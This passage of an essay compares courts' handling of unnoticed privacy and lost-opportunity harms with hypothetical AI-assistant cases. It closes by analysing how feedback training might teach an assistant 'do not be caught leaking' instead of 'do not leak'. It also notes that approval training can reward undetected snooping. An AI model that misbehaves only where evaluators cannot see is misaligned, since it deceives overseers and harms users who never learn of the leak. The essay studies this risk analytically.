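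People who don't know about a risk can't be anxious about it. Kavanaugh found it difficult to see how a risk could give standing to someone who was unaware of it. This closed off the second way of showing injury, but it was not the main reason the 6,332 class members lost. The other 1,853 had standing because a business had received the false label, and they did not have to show that they had known about it or suffered from it. TransUnion had pointed out that no lender had turned any class member down. The majority's test therefore depended more on whether the label had reached someone else than on whether the person it described had felt any harm.

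The majority may also have overestimated how many people were unaware. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), the class consisted of people who had received mailings from TransUnion about a potential match. But as Howe notes in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, only Ramirez had shown that he opened his. The majority treated the others as unaware because they hadn't proved otherwise. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought it was common sense that such a letter harms its recipient.

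Thomas's main argument was that, when the Constitution was new, someone who sued over a violation of her own rights had only to allege the violation. He wrote that she needed to show damage only if the defendant had breached a duty to the whole community, for example by overgrazing public land. The first Congress let copyright holders sue even if they had lost no money. The jury had found that TransUnion violated each class member's rights under the Act, so Thomas concluded that every member could sue.

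Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, but the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision* reports that she would count a risk of harm as one. The Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* recounts that she asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Her point is supported by the fact that TransUnion sent out about 23% of the reports within seven months, whereas most people who put an angry letter in a drawer have no plans to sell it. Kavanaugh could still answer that by the time of the trial nobody had to estimate the risk for those months, because both sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent out the other 77%.

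Schwartz objects to the drawer comparison for another reason. Congress passed the Act because credit bureaus were moving scattered paper files into central databases, and it meant to regulate what companies did with information inside those databases as well as what they sent out. Solove and Citron add that someone with a false report may put off applying for a loan or a job until she has corrected it. This harms only people who know about the error. Their argument about timing applies better to people who don't know, since such errors are hard to find and their consequences may appear only after the deadline for suing has passed.

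### Surveillance that nobody can prove

In Ramirez's case, everyone knew which reports TransUnion had sent out, but people who fear secret surveillance usually can't find out whether it has happened to them. In the Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged a 2008 change to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The change allowed the US government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing that each target was an agent of a foreign power. The plaintiffs were Americans, so the government could not lawfully target them under this provision, but their work involved calls and emails to people it might target, such as relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

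The justices again split five to four, and the majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five things happening. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another to do so, get approval from a special surveillance court, and succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and the plaintiffs would have to be party to those communications. The plaintiffs had no evidence about the government's choices because the government kept them secret.

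The plaintiffs also pointed to precautions they had already taken, such as traveling to meet people instead of calling them. Alito replied that nobody can create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the government would very likely intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. One of the lawyers stated that the government had already intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients before 2008. Breyer also observed that nobody in the case denied that intercepting a private conversation is a concrete injury. Both sides assumed that the government could injure someone by listening to her without her knowledge, but they disagreed about whether these plaintiffs had enough evidence that this would happen to them.

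Part of that disagreement comes from whether one considers a single conversation or many. If each of Alito's five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. But if a lawyer exchanges 500 messages with her contacts and each has an independent 1% chance of interception, the chance that the government intercepts at least one is over 99%. Real interceptions are not independent, since one refusal by the surveillance court could prevent many of them, but a risk that looks speculative for a single call can still be close to certain over a career.

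During the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito rejected this, partly because plaintiffs must prove their own standing. He also worried that a terrorist could learn whether the government was watching him by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it. This objection is serious when the secret itself needs protecting, but it doesn't apply to most secrets that companies keep about their customers.

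The plaintiffs warned that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. Alito answered that this would be no reason to find standing, and that other checks existed anyway. The surveillance court reviewed the government's procedures, phone and internet companies could challenge its orders, and the government had to notify people before using intercepted communications against them in court. Someone whose calls the government recorded but never used would not be notified under that rule.

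Less than four months after the decision, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. The documents revealed widespread surveillance under the law that the plaintiffs had challenged. Schwartz thinks an earlier leak might have changed the one vote that decided the case, and considers Breyer's view "entirely validated". The leaks support Breyer's estimate of the risk, but they might not have satisfied Alito, who wanted specific facts about the plaintiffs' own contacts.

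### Older claims that don't depend on being felt

Federal judges compare modern privacy injuries with older ones, but some older claims required no proof of damage. For example, a landowner can sue someone who walks across her land without permission even if the trespasser damages nothing, though she may win only a token sum.

In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a married couple in New Hampshire found a listening device in their bedroom and sued their landlord, who they said had hidden it there. He objected that they hadn't alleged that anyone had listened. The state's supreme court still let them sue for intrusion upon seclusion, the legal wrong of deliberately invading someone's private space or affairs. It held that they did not have to show that the landlord had passed anything on to others, although whether he had could affect their damages.

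The couple's situation was close to case A, in which an assistant opened letters from a woman's therapist but no human read them. Finding the device had distressed the couple, though. Their case shows that a hidden microphone can be an intrusion even if nobody listens, but it doesn't show what a court would do for people who never minded.

In 1960 William Prosser, whose classification of privacy claims many American courts adopted, wrote that intrusion upon seclusion mainly protects people's state of mind. Solove and Citron acknowledge this, but argue that intrusion violates a right and has nothing to do with spreading information. The *TransUnion* majority itself included intrusion among the intangible injuries that can give standing, so they ask why the 6,332 class members needed to show that TransUnion had sent their reports to anyone. The majority could reply that a false entry in a company's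 own file is more like defamation than like a microphone in a bedroom.

### Undetected tracking on websites

Since 2025, federal appeals courts have had to apply these comparisons to session replay software, which records a visitor's mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing so that a website's owner can replay the visit. Ashley Popa browsed a pet supply store's website that used Microsoft's version, Clarity, which she said collected more than 30 kinds of information. She sued Microsoft for invading her privacy and violating Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

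The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the dismissal of Popa's case in August 2025. Intrusion upon seclusion has to be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and Rakoff, who wrote the decision, found that Popa had identified nothing embarrassing or private in what Clarity collected. He compared the software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. That is a fair comparison for what Microsoft learned about her but less fair for how it learned it, since shoppers can usually see the clerk, and the clerk doesn't keep a recording of everything they did.

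The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had also agreed that month, in *Cook v. GameStop* (2025), that a visitor to a video game store's website had no concrete injury from the same software. But two months before Popa lost, other Ninth Circuit judges had revived claims about session replay on the website of the department store Bloomingdale's, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*.

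A Third Circuit decision of May 2026 most clearly shows what these judges look for. Eight people sued the outdoor retailers Bass Pro Shops and Cabela's over their use of session replay software. *Third Circuit Addresses Standing in Website Wiretapping Claims Again* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims of six and revived those of the other two, who had bought something. *Third Circuit Holds That Unauthorized Collection Of Credit Card Information* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2026) explains that these two had standing because the software had collected their credit card information.

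The two buyers presumably didn't notice the software any more than the six who only browsed did. Their claims survived because of what the software took, so even a strict federal court doesn't require the victim to have noticed the intrusion. By this standard, the woman in case A would have a better claim than Popa did, because letters from a therapist are far more private than an interest in pet supplies. The assistant's makers would surely point out, though, that she had given it access to her files.

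The plaintiffs also argued that the software providers could combine data to build profiles of them. Duane Morris' *Third Circuit Draws Standing Line* (2026) reports that this argument did not help even the two buyers, because they hadn't alleged that the companies had done so on these websites and identified the visitors. A visitor would find that very hard to discover. As in *Clapper*, the defendants held the evidence the plaintiffs needed.

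Courts draw the line between ordinary and sensitive information in different places. Maatman and colleagues think the May decision puts the appeals courts in conflict. The Congressional Research Service notes that even before *TransUnion*, one appeals court had held that a store did no concrete harm by printing ten digits of a customer's card number on a receipt, while another had found concrete harm when a store printed all sixteen. Courts also disagree about how closely a modern injury must match an old one. Rakoff explains that some require it to meet every element of the older claim, while others, including the Third Circuit, require only that it be the same kind of harm.

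Someone who lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in a state court, since Article III doesn't apply there. In the spring of 2026, the Third Circuit decided such a case, brought by a woman who had shopped online for pet stairs. According to Inside Class Actions' *Stand Aside* (2026), a lower federal court had twice ruled for the companies that tracked her. Both sides then accepted that, after the GameStop decision, she had no injury that a federal court could recognize. Mealey's' *Web Tracking Wiretap Case Remanded To State Court For Lack Of Standing* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit canceled the judgment in the companies' favor and sent her claim to a state court. Thomas had warned in *TransUnion* that rulings against a plaintiff's standing could turn out badly for the companies that win them.

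In practice, though, these rulings discourage claims. Hardly anyone would sue alone over a recording of their clicks, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a trial court relied on Popa's case in refusing to let a group of people sue together over online tracking.

### Secret surveillance and fear of misuse in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it accepted that the mere existence of a secret surveillance law can make someone a victim, even if he can't show that the government used the law against him. It then decided that the German law had enough safeguards. *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a Russian editor's complaint about the interception of mobile phone calls, set clearer conditions. The person complaining must be someone the law could affect. If he has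 an effective remedy in his own country, he must also show that his circumstances put him at particular risk of surveillance. Zakharov had no effective remedy in Russia, so he didn't have to show this, and he won.

Schwartz contrasts *Clapper* with *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), in which a Swedish organization challenged its government's bulk interception of communications. Much like the US government, Sweden argued that there was virtually no risk that it would keep the organization's messages for closer study. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the organization did not belong to any group that Sweden was targeting. It heard the complaint anyway, because proving that an intelligence agency is interested in you is "an almost impossible task".

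Schwartz sees the same common sense here as in Breyer's dissent, but the reasoning is different. Breyer thought the plaintiffs would probably be overheard, while the Strasbourg judges let people complain even if they probably wouldn't be, because otherwise nobody could challenge the law. Alito had considered and rejected that argument. The Strasbourg approach costs governments less than a large damages award would. Zakharov won a ruling that Russia's law was inadequate, but the court awarded him no compensation beyond his legal costs.

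European judges are stricter when people seek compensation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress, as well as for financial loss. In *UI v. Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice heard a case resembling *TransUnion*. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies and linked one man to a particular party. It didn't share the prediction with anyone, but he was offended and upset when he learned of it, and claimed €1,000. The court ruled that breaking the rules doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must also have suffered some damage, though it doesn't have to be serious. This man could therefore be compensated for the false label, but only because he had found out about it and minded.

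The Court of Justice treats fear in a similar way. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. A month later it ruled on a case in which an employee of a German electronics store had given a customer's documents to someone else by mistake, and the store had got them back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't enough if the other person never learned what the documents said. In 2024 it accepted that briefly losing control of one's data can also be damage, though the person must still show that she suffered from it. A company that conceals a breach well enough will therefore owe less compensation, because its customers won't know they have something to fear. But European regulators can fine a company without proof of damage.

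*Lloyd v. Google* (2021) tested whether people could claim compensation without showing any distress. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google had secretly tracked more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each of them, perhaps £750, for losing control of their data, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, required proof that the breach had cost a person money or distressed her, and loss of control alone did not qualify.

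The judges also noted that English courts can compensate people for loss of control, even without distress, under a separate claim called misuse of private information. Lloyd did not bring that claim because he would have had to show what Google had learned about each person and that the person could reasonably have expected it to stay private. Such individual evidence is hard to supply in a claim for millions of people at once.

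### Calo against Citron and Solove

Two well-known theories of privacy harm differ over how much harm from unnoticed intrusions the law should recognize. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo distinguishes subjective harm from objective harm. Subjective harm is feeling watched when you don't want to be, which causes anxiety or embarrassment. Objective harm is someone using information about you against you without your consent, as in identity theft. A peeping Tom who goes unnoticed and does nothing with what he sees causes neither, so Calo would say that he has violated his victim's privacy without harming her.

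By Calo's definition, the assistant in case A caused no privacy harm when it opened the letters. In case B, a manager dropped a woman from an interview because her assistant mentioned her breakdown. That looks like an objective harm, even though she never traced it to the assistant. The definition gives judges a workable limit, because they can ask whether the victim felt watched or whether someone used the information against her. But if the law requires harm, they must dismiss a claim against an undetected watcher who didn't use the information against her.

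Citron and Solove (2021), in *Privacy Harms*, want courts to recognize more kinds of harm, but they also question whether the law should always require harm. They argue that many privacy lawsuits exist to enforce rules, and that harm is irrelevant in those cases. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, was meant to make companies more careful, and a company that mislabels thousands of people is careless whether or not it sends out their reports. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, some people claim a trivial financial loss when their real complaint is about something more serious, because federal courts require a concrete injury.

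The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Calo's definition leaves room for a law against undetected spying, which Calo accepts is a violation of privacy. Citron and Solove's argument about enforcement doesn't depend on showing that an unfelt intrusion is harmful. They still differ on whether losing control over your information is a harm before anyone uses it. That difference matters a great deal in federal court, but much less to a legislature or company that only wants to stop the intrusion.

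### Where courts and feedback miss the same cases

Courts that require an injury someone felt or can prove miss many of the same events that user ratings miss. The woman in case A would be no more likely to sue over the letters than to give a thumbs-down, and in case B she couldn't trace her loss to the assistant, as a plaintiff must. A small number of successful lawsuits and a high approval rating are therefore both weak evidence that such intrusions are rare.

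The comparison shouldn't be taken much further, because courts turn people away for reasons unrelated to how bad an intrusion was. As Howe explains, the majority in *TransUnion* wanted judges to decide only real disputes and to leave the general enforcement of federal law to the president's administration. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court was especially reluctant to review how the rest of the government gathers intelligence. A developer who trains an assistant to leave private folders closed doesn't interfere with anyone else's powers, need a victim to come forward first, or risk making a defendant pay $60 million for a mistake that caused no one any loss.

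The developer may also have evidence that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not get, such as a log of every file the assistant opened. But while dismissing a claim only leaves an intrusion unpunished, training on approval can reward it, as in the example of the thorough search for the train ticket.

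## How courts treat opportunities people never knew they lost

A victim who learns of a secret recording can point to it in court, but someone who never saw a vacancy has no such record. In case C, where an AI assistant leaves a suitable job off a woman's shortlist, the loss is visible only if someone compares the list she got with the one she should have got. Two US federal appeals courts have faced this problem with housing advertisements on Facebook and reached different results.

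### An advertisement for people aged 50 and under

Neuhtah Opiotennione, who was 55, was looking for a place to rent around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property companies had aimed their Facebook ads for apartments there at users aged 50 or younger. She never saw the ads, and in 2019 she bought a home instead. When she learned how the companies had chosen their audience, she sued them for age discrimination, saying she would have clicked on the ads and applied for some of the apartments.

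In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* that Opiotennione had no standing because she had not suffered a concrete and personal injury. Judge Rushing (2025) observed that millions of Facebook users, including many under 50, could say they never saw the companies' ads. Facebook's algorithm decides which members of a target audience receive an ad, and the companies had also selected people by other traits, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods. Rushing therefore thought it speculative that Opiotennione would have received the ads without the age limit.

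Opiotennione mainly argued that she had lost the chance younger people had to receive the ads. Rushing replied that on this theory anyone outside the target group could sue. Discrimination can be an injury in itself, but only to someone who was personally denied something, such as a person who received lower Social Security benefits because of their sex. Opiotennione had not asked the companies for anything. She had searched for their apartments only by scrolling through her Facebook feed and waiting, while the details were on websites that anyone could read.

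Four civil-rights groups had urged the judges to let her sue. In the ACLU Foundation's *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2021), they relied on a 1993 Supreme Court decision about city contracts in Jacksonville, Florida. The contractors in that case did not have to show that they would have won a contract, because their injury was being unable to compete on an equal footing. The groups reasoned that a renter likewise needn't show that she would have got an apartment. A longer search also takes her time and money, even if she eventually finds the same information. They compared her to a Black customer whom a restaurant will serve only at the kitchen window, who is treated unequally even though he gets his meal.

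Their best point is that someone outside a targeted audience may never learn that an ad exists, whereas everyone who opens a newspaper sees the same ads. A renter can't visit the website of a landlord she has never heard of. Facebook let users ask why they were seeing an ad, but this option was available only to people who had received the ad. Rushing's observation that the information was available elsewhere partly answers this, because a general search for apartments in Washington might well have turned up these buildings, and Opiotennione's complaint gave no details of any such search.

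### Two friends and one search

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent living in New York, wanted to move to Manhattan. She searched for housing on Facebook Marketplace and got no ads for Manhattan. In early 2019, she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search. By her account, the friend got more ads, and they were for housing in places Vargas preferred.

A trial judge dismissed Vargas's lawsuit over Facebook's housing ads, partly because she hadn't identified any ad that she failed to see. In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of three judges revived it. They held that she didn't have to name the missing ads, since her whole complaint was that Facebook had concealed them. Judge Owens dissented because only paid ads used Facebook's targeting tools, and Vargas had not said whether the ads her friend saw were paid. He added that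 suitable housing might not have been available or advertised on Facebook at all. The majority thought it plausible that at least one of the ads was paid, though Vargas would still lose later if she couldn't prove it.

Rushing discussed this decision and found it different because Vargas and her friend had made the same request and received different answers. The two rulings therefore differ on whether the plaintiff asked for something and can show that someone else who made the same request got more. Opiotennione could show neither. This is a reasonable test of whether a denial was personal, but it also depends on luck, since Vargas would have had a much weaker case if she had searched alone and seen only her own disappointing list.

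The judges also differed in how much they were willing to infer. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a person can't describe what someone has hidden from her, while Rushing wanted facts suggesting that Opiotennione would otherwise have received the ads. Owens's dissent is closer to Rushing's view. Neither ruling establishes that Facebook's tools kept anyone from getting a home. A single comparison between friends is also weak evidence that race was the cause, because their past activity on Facebook might have differed in many ways too. The Ninth Circuit also chose not to make its decision binding precedent.

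### What a lost chance is worth

Suppose Facebook showed one of the apartment ads to 5% of its target audience. Without the age limit, Opiotennione would have had roughly a 5% chance of seeing it, so the limit probably made no difference to what she saw. A court that asks what would probably have happened must conclude that she lost nothing. But a court could also treat the 5% chance itself as her loss, as some courts do in other kinds of cases under a rule called loss of chance.

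The classic example is *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). Seymour Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, ran a beauty contest in which newspaper readers chose 50 finalists and he was to pick 12 of them for paid stage work. Eva Chaplin was a finalist, but his letter inviting her to an interview reached her too late. Hicks argued that nobody could know whether he would have picked her. The Court of Appeal held that this uncertainty did not excuse him from paying, and upheld a jury's award of £100.

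The jury didn't have to explain how it reached its figure, but the figure is reasonable. If all the finalists had equal chances, hers was 12 in 50, or 24%. The prizes were three-year engagements, four at £5 a week, four at £4 and four at £3, so they were worth £624 on average. Her chance was then worth about £150, before deducting what she could earn elsewhere in those three years.

The highest court in Massachusetts applied the same idea to medicine in 2008. Claims Journal's *Mass. High Court* (2008) reports that Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach pains for several years before his doctor ordered diagnostic tests in May 1999. Matsuyama died of stomach cancer that October, at 46. The jury put his chance of survival in 1995 at 37.5%, according to Quimbee's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*.

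Under the usual rule, his estate would have had to show that he would probably have lived. A doctor who destroyed a 37.5% chance would then owe nothing for the death, while one who destroyed a 51% chance would owe the full amount. Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, instead treated the prospect of survival as "something of value" in its own right. The court's formula multiplies the damages for a death by the chance that the doctor took away:

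award = full damages × (chance before the negligence − chance after it)

The jury set full damages at $875,000, and 37.5% of that is $328,125. This figure is right if the delay left Matsuyama with no chance. If he still had a 5% chance when the doctor finally ordered the tests, the award should have been 32.5% of $875,000, or $284,375.

The formula awards too little when some chance remains. If a doctor's negligence cuts 100 patients' chance of survival from 45% to 15%, 85 of them die instead of 55. The negligence therefore caused 30 of the 85 deaths, or about 35%. Each bereaved family gets only 30% of full damages under the formula, because it doesn't account for the patient's death, which makes it more likely that the negligence was the cause. The two methods give the same answer when no chance remains, as in case C, where a woman can't get a job she never applies for.

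The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to take this step for medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treating it reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Under the Massachusetts formula, that loss of 17 percentage points would be worth $148,750 if full damages were again $875,000. The Lords voted three to two to award him nothing for it. Even with prompt treatment he would probably not have been cured, so he could not show that the doctor's mistake had probably prevented a cure.

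Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% one, which is hard to deny from the patient's point of view. The majority worried about how compensating lost chances would affect everyone else. Baroness Hale pointed out that patients who can now show a 60% chance of recovery and receive full damages might then receive only 60% of them. Almost any personal injury claim could become a dispute over percentages.

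English judges do award damages for lost chances when the outcome depended on another person's decision, as it did for Chaplin. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a claimant must prove what she would probably have done, and can then recover for the chance that someone else would have decided in her favor. Case C has this structure. Suppose the missing job was worth $20,000 more to the woman than the one she got, and 15% of applicants like her get such jobs. If she would probably have applied, her lost chance is worth 15% of $20,000, or $3,000.

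To estimate the average damage from such omissions, a developer would also have to account for users who wouldn't have applied. If 60% would have applied, the average loss is $1,800 per omission. An assistant could learn from a penalty of that size, but the figures would have to come from records of vacancies and hiring, because the woman's rating of her shortlist contains none of them.

She would still need a legal claim before a court could award her the $3,000. Claims Journal reports that the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical negligence, where experts can often supply survival rates. Chaplin had a contract with Hicks, and she knew from his late letter what she had missed. A court can use loss of chance to value what might have happened, but only after somebody discovers that the outcome could have been different.

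### Notices that tell people what they lost

The law can help people discover a loss by requiring whoever caused it to tell them. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's required score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the company that supplied the report, so that the applicant can check it for errors.

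These notices would help someone like Sergio Ramirez, whose credit report wrongly linked him to terrorists. But the duty to send one begins with an application, so they would not help someone who never applied because a lender never showed her its offer. Rushing's requirement that a plaintiff ask for something excludes much the same people.

Employers must warn an applicant before they reject her because of a background report. It is less certain whether that protection covers rankings produced by AI. HR Dive (2026) describes a California lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which allegedly ranked applicants by their "likelihood of success" using reports the applicants did not know about.

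The EU's AI Act goes further in some ways. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include filtering job applications and placing targeted job advertisements. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to tell the people affected, which gives those people a reason to ask for an explanation.

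The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed those covering employment to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't use it effectively before then.

Even then, the right to an explanation may not help the woman in case C. It applies against the organization that uses the system to make a decision, and she is using the assistant herself, for private purposes. She might have a claim if the job site's own AI had hidden the vacancy, but probably not if her assistant had left it out. She would also need some reason to suspect that a decision about that vacancy had been made.

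### Testers who never wanted the apartment

The other device is to let people sue even if they went looking for discrimination. In 1978 Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, separately asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told Coleman several times that none were available and told Willis that some were. Both were testers sent to compare how the company treated them, and neither wanted an apartment.

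In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue anyway. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Congress had therefore given her a right to truthful information, and the lie violated that right whether or not she meant to rent. Willis could not sue on this ground because the company had told him the truth.

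This solves a problem that an ordinary renter can't solve alone. If the company had lied only to people who really wanted apartments, most of them would have believed it and looked elsewhere. Auditors also use this kind of paired test outside court to measure how often unequal treatment occurs.

Both Facebook rulings cite *Havens*. The Ninth Circuit compared Vargas and her friend to the testers, while Rushing thought *Havens* did not help Opiotennione because nobody had lied to her or refused a request from her. The civil-rights groups relied on a different part of *Havens*, which allowed a fair-housing organization to sue because discrimination had made its work of helping people find homes more costly. They argued that a slower search injures an individual renter too. Relying on that part of *Havens* has been riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court, in a case about an abortion drug,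 refused to extend it to organizations that spend money opposing a policy.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns job applicants who know they were rejected but don't know whether software was responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

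Mobley's case rests on disparate impact, a rule against practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, so he doesn't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Their qualifications and rejection rates differed, but she thought they were alike in the way that mattered because Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all "compete on unequal footing".

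The order also entitled these applicants to a notice about the case, which no employer had been obliged to send. Workday objected that this might mean notifying hundreds of millions of people. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that the company put the number of rejected applications at about 1.1 billion. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. Rushing had treated large numbers differently when she remarked that millions of people had not seen the apartment ads. The two judges were deciding different legal questions, but each applicant in Mobley's case had also asked for a job and not got it, while Opiotennione had no comparable refusal.

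Lin has ruled mostly against Workday since then. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she held that the federal law against age discrimination lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. In June she let claims under California law proceed even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly designed and run the screening from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* adds that she thought Workday could be liable in its own right, as the employers' agent.

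In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent much larger groups, including Black applicants, women and people with disabilities. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

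Workday's latest arguments show how hard such a loss is to prove. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. Employers decide whether to turn these features on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data that Workday and others handed over did not include it. If the records don't show who was scored or how old they were, it may be impossible to show whether the scoring was fair.

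The rejections are weak evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications through bad luck alone. Real chances vary widely, so the true share is probably higher.

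Workday's own comparison is no stronger. The company points out that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced with the features on and with them off.

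### Who could complain in case C

The woman in case C is in a position closer to Vargas's than to Opiotennione's, because she asks her assistant for suitable jobs every morning and it has given her an incomplete list. But Vargas could compare her results with those of a friend beside her, while this woman sees only her own list. The complaints she could bring depend on why the job was missing and what records survive.

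| Who complains | What they would have to show | Record they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, about discrimination | The assistant left the job out because of her age or another protected trait | A matched request from a younger user at the same time, with its results |
| The woman, about a broken promise | The maker had promised an honest search but favored an advertiser, and she would probably have applied | The vacancies the assistant found, how it ranked them and why it dropped this one |
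| A tester | The law gives her a right to truthful information about jobs, and the assistant violated it | Both testers' requests and shortlists |
| Many users together | The assistant leaves out such jobs more often for one group | Many users' shortlists, together with their ages or other traits |

Each of these complaints also faces legal obstacles. Lin's reasoning about agents covers a company that screens applicants for employers, but this assistant works for the applicant. Testers have a clear right to truthful information about housing, but US courts have disagreed about whether testers who don't want a job can sue under employment law. If the assistant searched honestly and missed the vacancy, probably nobody has a claim.

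The employer that posted the job might notice the problem before she does, because it can count how many people viewed the vacancy. But a low count could have many causes, and the employer has no reason to think of her. A developer could learn more by recording every vacancy the assistant considered and rejected. For jobs on sites the assistant never opened, someone would have to compare her shortlist with a list of vacancies from another source.

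## Whether good conduct learned from visible cases extends to hidden ones

People can rarely complain about a loss they never saw, so it would help a great deal if AI assistants behaved well even when nobody could check. Optimists about training on human feedback expect that they often will. Before its first rating, an assistant has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about secrets, gossip, snooping and trust, and has learned a good deal about what a breach of confidence is. Evaluators only have to penalize the leaks they notice to show that leaking is unwelcome. Similarly, a manager who reprimands a new employee for gossiping about one client doesn't expect to repeat the reprimand for every other client.

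A sceptic would reply that the employee may just have learned to gossip more quietly.

### Two rules that fit the same feedback

In case B, an assistant tells a hiring manager about a woman's breakdown, and the woman approves of the message without noticing the leak. Suppose she and other users have noticed similar leaks before and given them a thumbs-down. An assistant could learn from that feedback to avoid all such leaks, or only those that users are likely to notice.

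| Situation | "Do not leak" | "Do not be caught leaking" | Which gets the better rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would notice a leak | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Neither |
| She would miss it, and it adds nothing she likes | Keeps the secret | May leak | Neither |
| She would miss it, and it makes the reply warmer | Keeps the secret | Leaks | The reply that leaks |

If developers train only on leaks that she would notice, the two rules produce the same messages, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them. Adding cases where she would miss the leak doesn't help, because her ratings either are equal or favor the leak, as in the earlier calculation for case B.

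The optimists' case is therefore strongest when the assistant gains nothing by leaking, or when developers leave out cases that evaluators can't judge. Even then, the feedback is only compatible with the better rule, and something else has to make the model learn that rule rather than another. Similarly, Lang and colleagues proved that unlimited feedback can leave a person's values undetermined.

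When the feedback fits both "do not leak confidences" and "do not be caught leaking", the model learns whichever rule it finds easier. The second is more complicated because the model must recognize a leak and also predict what the evaluator will notice. A model that knows a lot about confidences and little about its evaluators will probably learn the first. But a model that has already spent months learning to predict what earns a high score can do both, and may need little further training to combine them. Which rule is easier could therefore differ between models and change during training.

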